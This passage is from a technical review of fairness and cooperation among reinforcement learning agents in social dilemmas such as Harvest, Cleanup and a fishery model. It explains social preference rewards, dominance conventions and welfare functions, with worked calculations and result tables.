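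| How the agents play | Average reward | Lowest reward | Average gap | Meetings where both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 1.5 | −2 | 3.3 | 0% |
| Opponents unknown, all attack 38% of the time | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 15% |
| Opponents unknown, two always attack and four always yield | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Each pair takes turns | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0% |

The second and third rows show the equilibria expected if agents can't tell their opponents apart. Compared with these equilibria, a ranking prevents fights and raises the average reward, but leaves the bottom agent worse off.

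The experiments confirm that ranks depend on agents recognizing their opponents. Dominance relationships became weaker the more often the researchers replaced an opponent's identity with a random one. Hiding identities therefore weakens ranks, but the calculation suggests that it could also bring back some of the fighting.

Taking turns would avoid both inequality and fighting. Agents in Chicken Coop can't do this reliably because they observe neither their last meeting nor a clock. The trade-off between equality and fighting therefore depends partly on what the designer lets them observe.

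Ranks can also change over time. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. These changes could make the agents' total rewards more equal over a long run.

Some studies define "hierarchy" without reference to reward. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) defines it by the direction information flows between agents. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) distinguishes leaders from followers by how strongly agents' actions depend on each other's states. The agents in that study share one objective, so a leader need not earn more than a follower.

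### Conventions that suit the majority

In Chicken Coop, all agents have the same abilities, and luck seems to decide their ranks. When abilities differ, a convention can put the same kind of agent at a disadvantage every time. *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Gelpi and Cunningham, 2023) showed this with a produce-and-trade game. Choppers succeed in 95% of their attempts to chop wood but only 15% of their attempts to mine stone, and miners have the reverse rates.

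Agents sell their goods to a market, which is itself a learning agent. When an agent offers something for sale, the market sees only the agent's identity code and has to guess whether the agent is selling wood or stone. The agent exchanges two units for one coin if the guess is right and wastes a turn otherwise. The code contains a group label and an individual number. In the wood group, most agents are choppers and a minority are miners, while the stone group is the reverse.

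Half of the 900 simulations had a market that learned, and half had one that guessed at random. With random guesses, minority agents mostly did the work they were good at. With a learning market, they spent slightly more time on the work they were bad at, because the market predicted they would offer their group's usual good. The average reward rose, but only because the majority gained more than the minority lost. The pressure to conform was stronger in larger populations and when the minority was smaller.

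A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose agents do nothing but gather and sell, and each agent picks the good that earns it more. The table gives the expected number of coins per 100 steps:

| What the market guesses | Majority agent | Minority agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wood or stone at random | 24 | 24 |
| The group's usual good | 32 | 7 |
| The good each agent is skilled at producing | 32 | 32 |

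A minority agent earns more by producing the good it is unskilled at only if the market expects the group's usual good at least 92% of the time. Below 92%, it earns more by producing the good it is skilled at, even though most of its sales will fail.

Whether guessing the group's usual good raises the average reward depends on the size of the minority. If 90% of agents belong to the majority, the average rises from 24 coins to 30, but if only 60% do, it falls to 22. Tang and colleagues average the reward over groups with different proportions, so their result could hide cases in which the convention lowers a group's average.

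The last row of the table shows that random guessing is a weak comparison. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2024), agents first had identity codes unrelated to their skills. The market learned to recognise individuals, and its guesses matched their skills 95% of the time. When part of the code was then made a group label, with twice as many majority as minority agents in each group, the market relied on the label, although it could still have learned each agent's skill. Compared with individual recognition, the majority earned more, the minority earned less, and total earnings were slightly lower, though still higher than under random guessing.

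The number of agents matters because a market can learn a few labels faster than it can learn about hundreds of individuals. With 100 agents, the market mostly predicted that minority agents would act according to their skills, but with 600 it almost always predicted that they would follow their group.

The convention also outlasted its original cause. Gelpí and colleagues replaced the agents 20% at a time with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their labels, then replaced the market. Each new agent learned from a market adapted to the old behaviour, and the new market learned from agents that had adapted to the old market. The convention grew stronger. Total reward fell well below its earlier level because half of the newcomers had skills that didn't match their group's usual work.

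Designers can therefore try to prevent such a convention by keeping group labels out of the identity codes, at least until agents in the market have learned to recognise individuals. Once the convention exists, gradual turnover isn't enough to remove it. Scrambling the labels might work, but the study didn't test this.

In the earlier study, all agents with the same group and speciality shared one network, so a single minority agent could not learn a different strategy from the rest. This limits how far the results apply to independent learners.

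### Giving agents a shared signal

Labels helped agents in the market coordinate, but they tied each agent's role to its group. A signal that all agents can see, such as the day of the week, lets them coordinate by taking turns instead. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) tested this in a model of a fishery. At each step, an agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. It observes only its own previous effort and reward, and the signal, which is a number that cycles through a fixed set of values and has no connection to the fish.

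In the model, the catch is proportional to both the stock and the total effort. If all N agents fish at full effort, they catch a share N/(2S) of the stock, where S is the level the stock would settle at without fishing. With the growth rate used in most of the experiments, the remaining fish multiply by up to e ≈ 2.72 before the next step. A small stock can therefore recover only if

$$\left(1 - \frac{N}{2S}\right)e > 1, \quad \text{or } S > 0.79N$$

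Below this limit, the fish can survive only if some agents hold back. The table gives results for fisheries at 90% of the limit, averaged over eight training runs. Each episode ends after 500 steps or when the fish run out.

| Agents | Signal | Total catch | Length of episode | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 341 | 500 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Yes | 500 | 500 | 0.97 |
| 32 | No | 166 | 275 | 0.97 |
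| 32 | Yes | 637 | 500 | 0.98 |
| 64 | No | 101 | 53 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Yes | 1,517 | 500 | 0.98 |

Without the signal, the 64 agents had almost perfectly equal catches because they all overfished until nothing was left. With it, their catches were slightly less equal but 15 times as large. In the group of 16, the fish lasted with or without the signal, and the signal raised both the catch and equality.

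The agents used the signal to fish at different times. In one group of four, two agents fished on the first and third values of the signal, and the other two on the second and fourth. Without a signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. In another run, two agents with a three-value signal took turns fishing on two of the values and both rested on the third, which gave the fish stock time to recover.

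The number of values in the clock signal doesn't have to match the number of agents. For 32 agents in three moderately scarce fisheries, a signal with 16 values raised the total catch by an average of 263%, and one with 48 values by 474%. A designer can therefore add a clock without knowing the exact group size.

The signal doesn't always help. At 80% of the limit, 64 agents exhausted the fish after about 67 steps even with the signal. When Danassis and colleagues replaced PPO with another algorithm, DDPG, the agents never learned to fish sustainably, with or without the signal. The signal also doesn't guarantee fair turns. Agents could settle on a schedule in which some fish more often than others, so equality still has to be measured.

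### Does a lasting resource require inequality?

In Harvest, the agent that controlled a territory kept its apples growing, while agents with open access exhausted theirs. Perolat and colleagues conclude that sustainable harvesting emerges more readily in "privatized" zones. If so, adding entrances to make returns more equal might also make agents more likely to destroy the resource.

The experiment with a single tagger partly supports this argument by showing that an agent can learn to harvest carefully when it can keep others out. But most of the map lay outside that agent's territory, and the apples there ran out, so the result doesn't show that the group as a whole harvested more, or for longer, than it would have without an owner.

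The four maps could provide a better test because they differ in how easily agents can exclude others. However, Perolat and colleagues report equality for each map but not efficiency or sustainability, so it is unknown whether apples lasted longer on the walled maps with single entrances, which were less equal.

The fishery shows that a resource can last without much inequality. But its agents had no territories or weapons, so a shared signal might not work as well in Harvest, where an agent that waits for its turn may lose the last apples in a patch to a neighbour.

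Private territories don't have to make agents unequal either. If four of 12 agents each own one of four equally productive regions and the other eight get nothing, equality is 4/12 = 0.33. If the same area were divided into 12 equally productive regions, one per agent, equality would be 1. Each owner would have the same incentive to preserve its apples in both cases, as long as the smaller regions could still sustain themselves.

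To test the trade-off directly, researchers could train agents on an open map, a map with four regions and a map with 12, keeping the total supply of apples as similar as possible. They should report efficiency, sustainability, equality and the smallest return for each run. If the apples lasted and equality was high on the map with 12 regions, the inequality would be due to the shortage of territories rather than to exclusion itself. The smallest return would also show whether agents without a territory are worse off than on the open map, where everyone has access but the apples may run out.

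## Changing what each agent is rewarded for

Walls, clocks and apple supplies change what agents can do but leave their rewards alone. A designer can also change the rewards by giving each agent a social preference, an extra reward term that depends on how the other agents are doing. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Record every agent's game reward at each step, such as 1 for an apple.
2. Keep a running score of how well each agent has done lately.
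3. Compute each agent's social term from these scores.
4. Add the term to the agent's game reward, and train the agent on the sum.
5. Evaluate the group on game rewards alone.

Efficiency and equality scores should leave out the social terms, a step that is easy to forget. With those terms included, an agent that eats well can have a low training reward because it is penalized for being ahead, and an altruistic agent can have a high training reward without eating anything.

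### Inequity aversion

Inequity aversion began as an economic model of why people in experiments share money that they could keep. It penalises an agent for earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity, nicknamed envy) and for earning more (advantageous inequity, or guilt). The nicknames stand for two terms in a formula, not for feelings. Hughes and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the model to games with many steps:

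$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\, D_i^t - \beta\, A_i^t$$

$$D_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, e_j^t > e_i^t}(e_j^t - e_i^t), \qquad A_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, e_j^t < e_i^t}(e_i^t - e_j^t)$$

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

$r_i^t$ is agent i's game reward at step t, and $u_i^t$ is the reward it learns from. $D_i^t$ is the average amount by which the other agents are ahead of agent i, counting those behind it as zero. $A_i^t$ is the average amount by which agent i is ahead of the others, counting those ahead of it as zero. The weight α sets the strength of envy, and β sets the strength of guilt. The smoothed reward $e_j^t$ is a fading sum of agent j's past rewards, where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast the sum fades. Hughes and colleagues mistakenly printed the other agent's index on both smoothed rewards in the guilt term, so the formula above follows Demir and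 colleagues.

Suppose an agent has a smoothed reward of 2, and the other two agents have 5 and 1. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the penalty is

- envy: (5/2) × (5 − 2) = 7.5
- guilt: (0.05/2) × (2 − 1) = 0.025

or 7.525 in total. If the agent has just eaten an apple, it learns from a reward of 1 − 7.525 = −6.525.

Smoothing is necessary because agents eat at different moments. Without it, an agent would be ahead only at the instant of eating. But it also makes the weights stronger than they look, because the agent is penalized for the same gap at every step until the gap fades. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the values Demir and colleagues use, a smoothed reward takes about six steps to lose half its size, and the penalties for one apple add up to about nine times the first penalty. Two studies with the same α but different values of λ therefore don't have equally envious agents.

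### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues first checked that the formula produces the intended behaviour by placing two agents in separate rooms with buttons. Agents with guilt pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to the other room. Agents with envy pressed a button that removed the richer agent's apples, even though they gained none themselves, so envy can make agents more equal by making one of them poorer.

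In the main experiments, five agents played Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, groups in which all five had guilt collected much more than ordinary learners, and two of the five did most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. An envious agent can fine a free rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

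Guilt works in Cleanup only if most of the group has it. A simplified model in the paper's supplement suggests why. Suppose a defector earns more than a cooperator in the short run. The guilt penalty grows with the share of the group that cooperates, since those are the agents the defector is ahead of. It cancels the whole advantage only if

$$B \times (\text{share of cooperators}) > 1$$

where B is the guilt weight. The best weight in the experiments was β = 0.05, which could never satisfy this condition on its own. But the model leaves out smoothing, which raises the effective weight to β/(1 − γλ). If γλ were 0.975, B would be 2, and guilt would outweigh the gain from defecting once more than half the group cooperated.

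The results in Harvest were the reverse. Guilt in all five agents improved outcomes slightly, while envy improved them greatly, even when only one agent had it. The envious agent fined others that over-harvested, which immediately made over-harvesting less rewarding. Guilt gives a noisier signal in this game because the gaps between agents depend on where the apples are.

In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the social term, which supports their view that the term works as an early warning. An agent that strips a patch loses reward only much later, when no apples grow back, and learners have trouble connecting the two events. An immediate social term makes the connection easier.

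Hughes and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in Harvest but lost a huge part of their reward to fines. Each fine takes 51 points from the group. For example, if envy raises a group's harvest from 500 apples to 800 but the agents also impose ten fines, the total return is 800 − 510 = 290, less than the original 500. A study of envy should therefore plot apples and returns separately.

### Later tests of inequity aversion

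Later studies disagree about whether inequity aversion helps in Harvest. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose trained groups of seven agents (*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, 2026), while Wei, Ogura and colleagues trained pairs (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, written for a 2022 conference and posted in July 2026).

| Study | Agents | Effect of a hit | Result compared with ordinary learners |
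|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | Fine | More apples, but heavy losses to fines |
| Wei and colleagues | 2 | Fine | Slightly worse (0.43 points per step against 0.49) |
| Demir and colleagues | 10 | Time-out | Better |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | Fine | Far worse (total return of −1,935) |

A total of −1,935 corresponds to about 38 fines per episode if nobody eats. Mohamed and colleagues say their agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

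The size of the fine may explain such a collapse. A fine puts its target about 50 points behind everyone else. If the target is envious, with α = 5, its penalty at that step is about 5 × 50 = 250, so it has a strong reason to fine the others in return. A single envious agent among ordinary learners wouldn't start this chain of retaliation, because ordinary learners don't compare their rewards with anyone else's. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to do so by varying the number of envious agents and the size of the fine.

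### Social value orientation

A social value orientation is a target balance between an agent's own reward and the rewards of others, written as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compare this target with the actual balance, which they call the reward angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad u_i = r_i - w\,|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta|$$

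where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents and w is a weight. In practice the rewards in the angle are smoothed, as in inequity aversion. A target of 0° describes an individualist, 45° an agent that aims to earn as much as the others do on average, and 90° an altruist that wants the others to get everything.

If an agent receives a reward of 2 and two others receive 5 and 1, the others' average is 3 and the angle is arctan(3/2) = 56.3°. This is 11.3°, or 0.2 radians, from a target of 45°. With w = 0.2, the penalty is 0.04 if the code uses radians and 2.3 if it uses degrees, so a study should state the unit.

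The two preferences measure different things. If the agent had a reward of 3, its angle would be 45° and it would receive no penalty, since the others average 3. Inequity aversion would still penalize it by 5.05 for being behind one agent and ahead of the other. Multiplying everyone's reward by ten leaves the angle unchanged but makes the inequity penalty ten times as large.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target angle, while in others the targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. Their version of Harvest has separate patches of apples.

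| Population | Return, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Return, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The equality scores in Cleanup mean little where the return is close to zero or negative.

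Pure altruists collected a lot but shared it very unequally. An altruist's penalty is smallest when it earns nothing and the others earn plenty, but some agents have to eat the apples for the group to earn anything. Most agents therefore worked or held back for the benefit of a few that specialised in eating. In Cleanup, the mixed population with a mean of 75° collected more than the pure altruists and shared it more equally.

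McKee and colleagues credit the mixture, but their experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the angle. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so slightly weaker altruism alone might explain the result. At 45°, where they trained both kinds of population, the mixed ones collected 15% more in Harvest, but their results varied much more between runs. Neither kind collected much in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of target angles helped slightly in Harvest when the mean was high (p = 0.03), but had no clear effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30). They also chose w by training only altruists, so its value may not suit the other populations.

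In the mixed populations examined more closely, agents with higher targets behaved more cooperatively. They spared the last apple in a patch more often, kept farther from other agents, and cleaned more of the river. They also left to clean while apples were still in view, instead of waiting until the field was empty.

### Altruism combined with fairness

The unequal altruists suggest combining concern for others with concern for equality. Wei and colleagues do this with the Altruistic and Fairness Preference, or AFP. For two agents with positive returns, its utility is

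$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

In this formula α measures selfishness, not envy. The agent ignores the other's return at α = 1 and its own at α = 0. ρ sets how much the agent cares about fairness. At ρ = 1 the utility is a weighted average of the two returns, so the agent is indifferent to inequality as such. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the utility approaches the smaller of the two returns. The paper says that agents with ρ = 0 don't consider inequality, but under its formula this is true at ρ = 1.

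The next table applies the formula with α = 0.3 to three ways of dividing ten apples:

| Own return, other's return | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9, 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 1, 9 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 1 |

Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup. At these values, an agent still slightly prefers getting one apple out of ten to an equal split, so its concern for fairness mostly offsets its altruism.

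AFP uses the rewards that follow an action, whereas inequity aversion compares what agents have earned so far. Under inequity aversion, an agent that has just cleaned the river counts as poor even if it is about to eat. AFP handles positive and negative returns separately because its formula doesn't work for negative numbers.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all attempts to clean fail. They trained ten pairs with each kind of reward and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

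| Training reward | Reward per step | Equality of reward | Equality of labour | Pairs with two cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Average of both agents | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

These equality scores use the stretched scale E', on which a monopoly scores 0, so they aren't comparable with E elsewhere.

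In Cleanup, the coefficients had different effects. Lowering selfishness increased the total amount of cleaning, but when selfishness was extremely low, reward and labour both became much less equal, much as they had among McKee and colleagues' altruists. Strengthening the preference for fairness by lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 made reward and labour more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning.

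In Harvest, AFP pairs collected 0.72 apples per step, against 0.49 for selfish agents, but this result comes from a single random seed. Fairness mattered little in Harvest, where varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference with five agents, probably because rewards were already nearly equal. AFP agents also tend not to punish free riders, which avoids losses to fines but leaves them without a defence against free riding.

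### The fair altruistic utility

Logarithms offer another way to combine the two concerns. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, propose the utility

$$u_i = \log R^i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log R^j$$

where α is now the level of altruism. One more apple raises the logarithm of a return by 0.22 if the agent had four apples, but only by 0.02 if it had 40. An altruistic agent therefore gains most by helping whoever has least.

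Xu and colleagues calculate how much altruism makes mutual cooperation stable in a two-player dilemma:

$$\alpha \geq \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

The Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier has S = 0, and zero has no logarithm. Adding one point to every payoff makes R = 4, P = 2, S = 1 and T = 5, which gives a threshold of 0.223/1.386 = 0.16. Adding two points instead gives 0.20. The threshold therefore depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary, while the self-interest level of Willis and colleagues does not.

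A stable outcome may also be hard to reach. The formula only ensures that an agent has no reason to defect on a cooperator. In the example with one added point, an agent facing a defector does better by cooperating only if α exceeds log 2/(log 5 − log 2) = 0.76. Between 0.16 and 0.76, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so agents that start out selfish may never stop defecting.

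For longer games, Xu and colleagues replace the payoffs with expected returns. When an agent updates its policy, it divides the effect of an action on each agent by that agent's expected return, so effects on agents with lower expected returns count for more.

They tested this with seven agents in Cleanup. At α = 1, where every agent has the same objective, the group ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents that maximised the plain sum of returns. Under the plain sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. Of the altruism levels compared, α = 0.7 gave the most apples and α = 1 the fewest, probably because fully altruistic agents learn partly from rewards unrelated to their own actions, whereas at lower levels each agent's own harvest counts for more.

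These results need repeating under harder conditions, because episodes lasted only 100 steps and Xu and colleagues say that seven agents put too little pressure on the apple supply. The ranges around the curves come from a moving window over training, so they don't show how much separately trained groups differ. The method also has no proof of convergence.

### When agents have different payoffs

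These preferences treat a gap in reward as a sign that someone has behaved badly or needs help. That makes sense if agents are alike, but if they differ in abilities or payoffs, a gap can appear even when everyone cooperates. Demir and colleagues show the problem in *Fairness over Equality* with prison terms. Two suspects face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second gets five extra years in every case because of an earlier conviction:

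| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the first suspect cooperates, the second serves one year less by defecting (−5 instead of −6). Inequity aversion makes defecting much more tempting, because the second suspect serves five years more than the first if both cooperate but only two years more if it defects. With an envy weight of 3, its utility is −6 − 15 = −21 if it cooperates and −5 − 6 = −11 if it defects, so the gain from defecting rises from 1 to 10.

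Demir and colleagues' remedy is to place each payoff within that agent's own range. The first suspect's payoffs run from −3 to 0 and the second's from −8 to −5. Subtracting the minimum and dividing by the width of the range, which is 3 for both, gives

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **First defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

After normalisation, the two suspects are equal when both cooperate, and a lone defector is ahead. The normalised values are used only for this comparison, and the agent's own reward is unchanged. With a guilt weight of 0.05, defecting on a cooperator therefore gains the second suspect 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Normalisation removes the false incentive to defect but not the original temptation, which a stronger guilt term would have to overcome.

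The same problem appeared when Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in Harvest, five earning 1.5 per apple and five earning 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for being behind. But under their formula, a low-reward agent benefits from eating. With their envy weight of 3, one apple narrows its gap to each of the five richer agents by 0.5, which immediately cuts its penalty by 5 × (3/9) × 0.5 = 0.83, in addition to the 0.5 reward for the apple. The low-reward agents' inactivity therefore looks more like a failure of learning than a best response. Most changes in an agent's penalty come from what the other nine agents do, which may make it hard for the agent to learn the effect of its own actions.

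Under a social value orientation of 45°, the low-reward agents kept moving but appeared to target the high-reward ones. This is inferred from the longer time that high-reward agents spent out of play, but the incentive is clear. If every low-reward agent has a smoothed reward of 1 and every high-reward agent has 3, a low-reward agent has an angle of about 65°. Zapping a high-reward agent and keeping it out of play until its smoothed reward has faded lowers that angle by 4°, while doing the same to another low-reward agent lowers it by just over 1°. Low-reward agents therefore get closer to 45° by zapping high-reward agents, however carefully those agents harvest.

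Demir and colleagues made three changes to both methods:

- **Normalised rewards.** Each agent's smoothed reward is placed between the lowest and highest values it has had so far.
- **Individual weights.** A multiplier gives agents with more influence a stronger social term. In Harvest with inequity aversion, it was 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward ones.
- **Local information.** Agents learn the scores of those they can see, and pass on their latest information about the rest.

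With these changes, both types of agent harvested actively in Harvest, and the gap in time out of play disappeared. In Coins, where one agent earned more per coin than the other, ordinary inequity aversion produced only partial cooperation. With the revised version, both agents learned to collect only coins of their own colour, and learned this faster. Normalisation also removes an ambiguity in the reward angle. Without it, an agent with a reward of 2 whose rivals average −2 has the same angle, −45°, as an agent with −2 whose rivals average 2, even though the first is far ahead and the second is far behind.

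The experiments test all three changes at once against the original methods, so they don't show which change mattered most. The multipliers, which the researchers had to set by hand, also changed the overall strength of the social term.

Normalisation can also hide real exclusion, because the range is based on what an agent has earned rather than what it could earn. If rivals have always kept an agent away from the good patches, its highest score so far may be tiny, and it will count as doing well whenever it gets near that score. A designer who knows the agents' true payoffs should use those to set the range. Otherwise, training each agent alone would give a better estimate of what it could earn.

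### Exploitation by other agents

An agent that cares about others can lose out to one that doesn't. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt worked only when nearly every agent had it. A selfish newcomer in Cleanup could eat while the guilty agents cleaned.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied populations that mix agents with different rewards. In each population, sixteen agents chose partners and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with them. Eight agents shared one type of reward, and the other eight each had a different type. The types included selfish agents, agents rewarded for cooperating, and agents rewarded for defecting. The moral agents learned only from their moral reward, not from a sum of moral and game reward, so the results show these preferences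 in an extreme form.

Agents with cooperative preferences generally earned less in the game than selfish or hostile ones. Agents penalized for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in its previous game did worst. They learned to pick defectors as partners, because they couldn't incur the penalty with a defector, and the defectors then exploited them.

Agents rewarded for equality had no reason to prefer 3 points each to 1 point each, because their reward was highest whenever both players earned the same. Populations with a majority of these agents were the most equal, but largely because both players defected. A preference for equality alone can therefore leave both players with equally low returns, which is why AFP and the fair altruistic utility also reward higher returns.

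Selfish agents nevertheless cooperated most in the population with an equality-seeking majority, at close to 50%. They mostly defected in the other populations, including those where most agents were rewarded for cooperating unconditionally. A designer therefore can't assume that cooperative agents will make selfish ones cooperate more. One easy check is to add a selfish learner to the group during training and compare its return with everyone else's.

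### Doing without other agents' rewards

Social preferences normally require every agent to know the others' rewards. A simulation can supply them, but competing vehicle manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to let their vehicles share them. Demir and colleagues' local version limits which agents share rewards with each other, but agents still have to report their rewards truthfully.

Mohamed and colleagues replace the reports with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies this model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates go into the usual social terms. During training, agents still need access to each other's observations and actions.

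They compared this approach with true rewards in a five-agent version of Cleanup:

| | Benevolent agents, true rewards | Inequity-averse agents, estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,530 | About 12% lower |
| Poorest agent | Earns nothing | Earns about as much as the others |
| Cleaning | Two agents do 96% | Each agent does about a fifth |

The benevolent agents were rewarded when the others' average reward rose. The inequity-averse agents shared both the apples and the work, and did better than inequity-averse agents with true rewards.

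The version with estimates also had a look-ahead, which adds the rewards an agent is likely to get from its present position. The look-ahead may explain much of the improvement, so the result doesn't show that less accurate information makes agents fairer. Without a look-ahead, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if apples will soon grow for the cleaner. With true rewards, no look-ahead and a strong guilt weight, agents stopped eating altogether.

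The look-ahead can also harm cooperation. When inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead saw only a 15-by-15-square window, cooperation collapsed, although their reward estimates were as accurate as before. Removing the look-ahead partly restored it. The agents had been reacting to reward gaps that arose because they saw different parts of the map.

Estimated rewards also fail to capture differences in what agents value. When two of the five agents earned 2 per apple instead of 1, they ate about as many apples as the others and ended with about twice the return. The same happened with true rewards, so none of the methods adjusted the division of apples for the different values.

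Another limitation is that most social terms reset with each episode. In Mohamed and colleagues' Escape Room with five agents, three have to pull a lever, losing 1 each, before the other two can leave and gain 10 each. Groups that learned to escape always left the same agents at the lever. Adding a record of returns from earlier episodes spread the losses among the agents, but the total return fell to about a quarter of the maximum because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

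### Choosing the weights

Published weights don't transfer well between games. Hughes and colleagues found that an envy weight of 5 worked best, but Demir and colleagues used 3 in Harvest and 0.05 in Coins. For social value orientation, w ranges from 0.004 in Coins (Demir and colleagues) to 0.2 in Harvest (McKee and colleagues). The right value depends on the size of the rewards, the smoothing and the penalty for a hit, so researchers need to search for it again in each new environment.

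Searching for the settings with the highest total return can select an unequal group. Mohamed and colleagues therefore selected settings twice, once by total return and once by Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing. In the five-agent Cleanup, selecting by total return led to benevolent agents with true rewards, whose Nash welfare was 70, while selecting by Nash welfare led to inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards, who scored 270.

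Their procedure is a good model for other studies:

1. Train every candidate setting with a few random seeds (they used three).
2. Score each setting by its mean minus its standard deviation, which favours settings that work every time.
3. Fix the choice, then train new groups with seeds that played no part in the search (they used eight).
4. Report only the results from the new groups.

Ordinary learners should get as much tuning as learners with a social preference. Otherwise, the learners with the preference may perform better only because the researchers searched harder for good settings for them.

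Adding a social term can change the overall scale of an agent's reward, which alone can affect learning. To test whether the social part matters, Mohamed and colleagues ran a further control in which the added term depended only on the agent's own rewards. In Harvest, this control had the highest Nash welfare of any method, including those that took other agents into account.

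## Training the whole group on a fairness objective

Social preferences give each agent its own mixture of selfish and social reward. A designer who trains every agent, such as a city that runs all its traffic lights, can more directly pursue fairness by choosing a social welfare function, which scores the returns of the whole group, and training all the agents to raise that score.

### Four welfare functions

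Let $R^{(1)}$ be the lowest return in a group of N agents, $R^{(2)}$ the second lowest, and so on up to $R^{(N)}$. Four functions are common:

- the utilitarian sum, $R^{(1)} + \dots + R^{(N)}$
- minimum welfare, $R^{(1)}$
- Nash welfare, the product $R^{(1)} \times \dots \times R^{(N)}$, or its Nth root, which gives the same ranking
- generalised Gini welfare, $w_1 R^{(1)} + \dots + w_N R^{(N)}$, where the weights fall from the poorest agent to the richest

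With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, returns of 10, 10, 10 and 70 have a generalised Gini welfare of 4 + 3 + 2 + 7 = 16. Four returns of 20 score 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20, although their total is lower (80 against 100). The table adds two more groups and gives Nash welfare as a fourth root:

| Returns | Sum | Minimum | Nash | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 70 | 100 | 10 | 16.3 | 16 |
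| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19, 60, 60, 60 | 199 | 19 | 45.0 | 43.6 |
| 0, 60, 60, 60 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Each column ranks the four groups in a different order. The sum does not depend on how returns are distributed. Minimum welfare ranks the second group above the third because its poorest agent earns one point more, even though its total is 119 points lower. Nash welfare ranks the last group lowest because one agent earns zero, and would do so however much the other three earned. Generalised Gini welfare ranks the same group second, because the other agents' high returns can make up for the zero.

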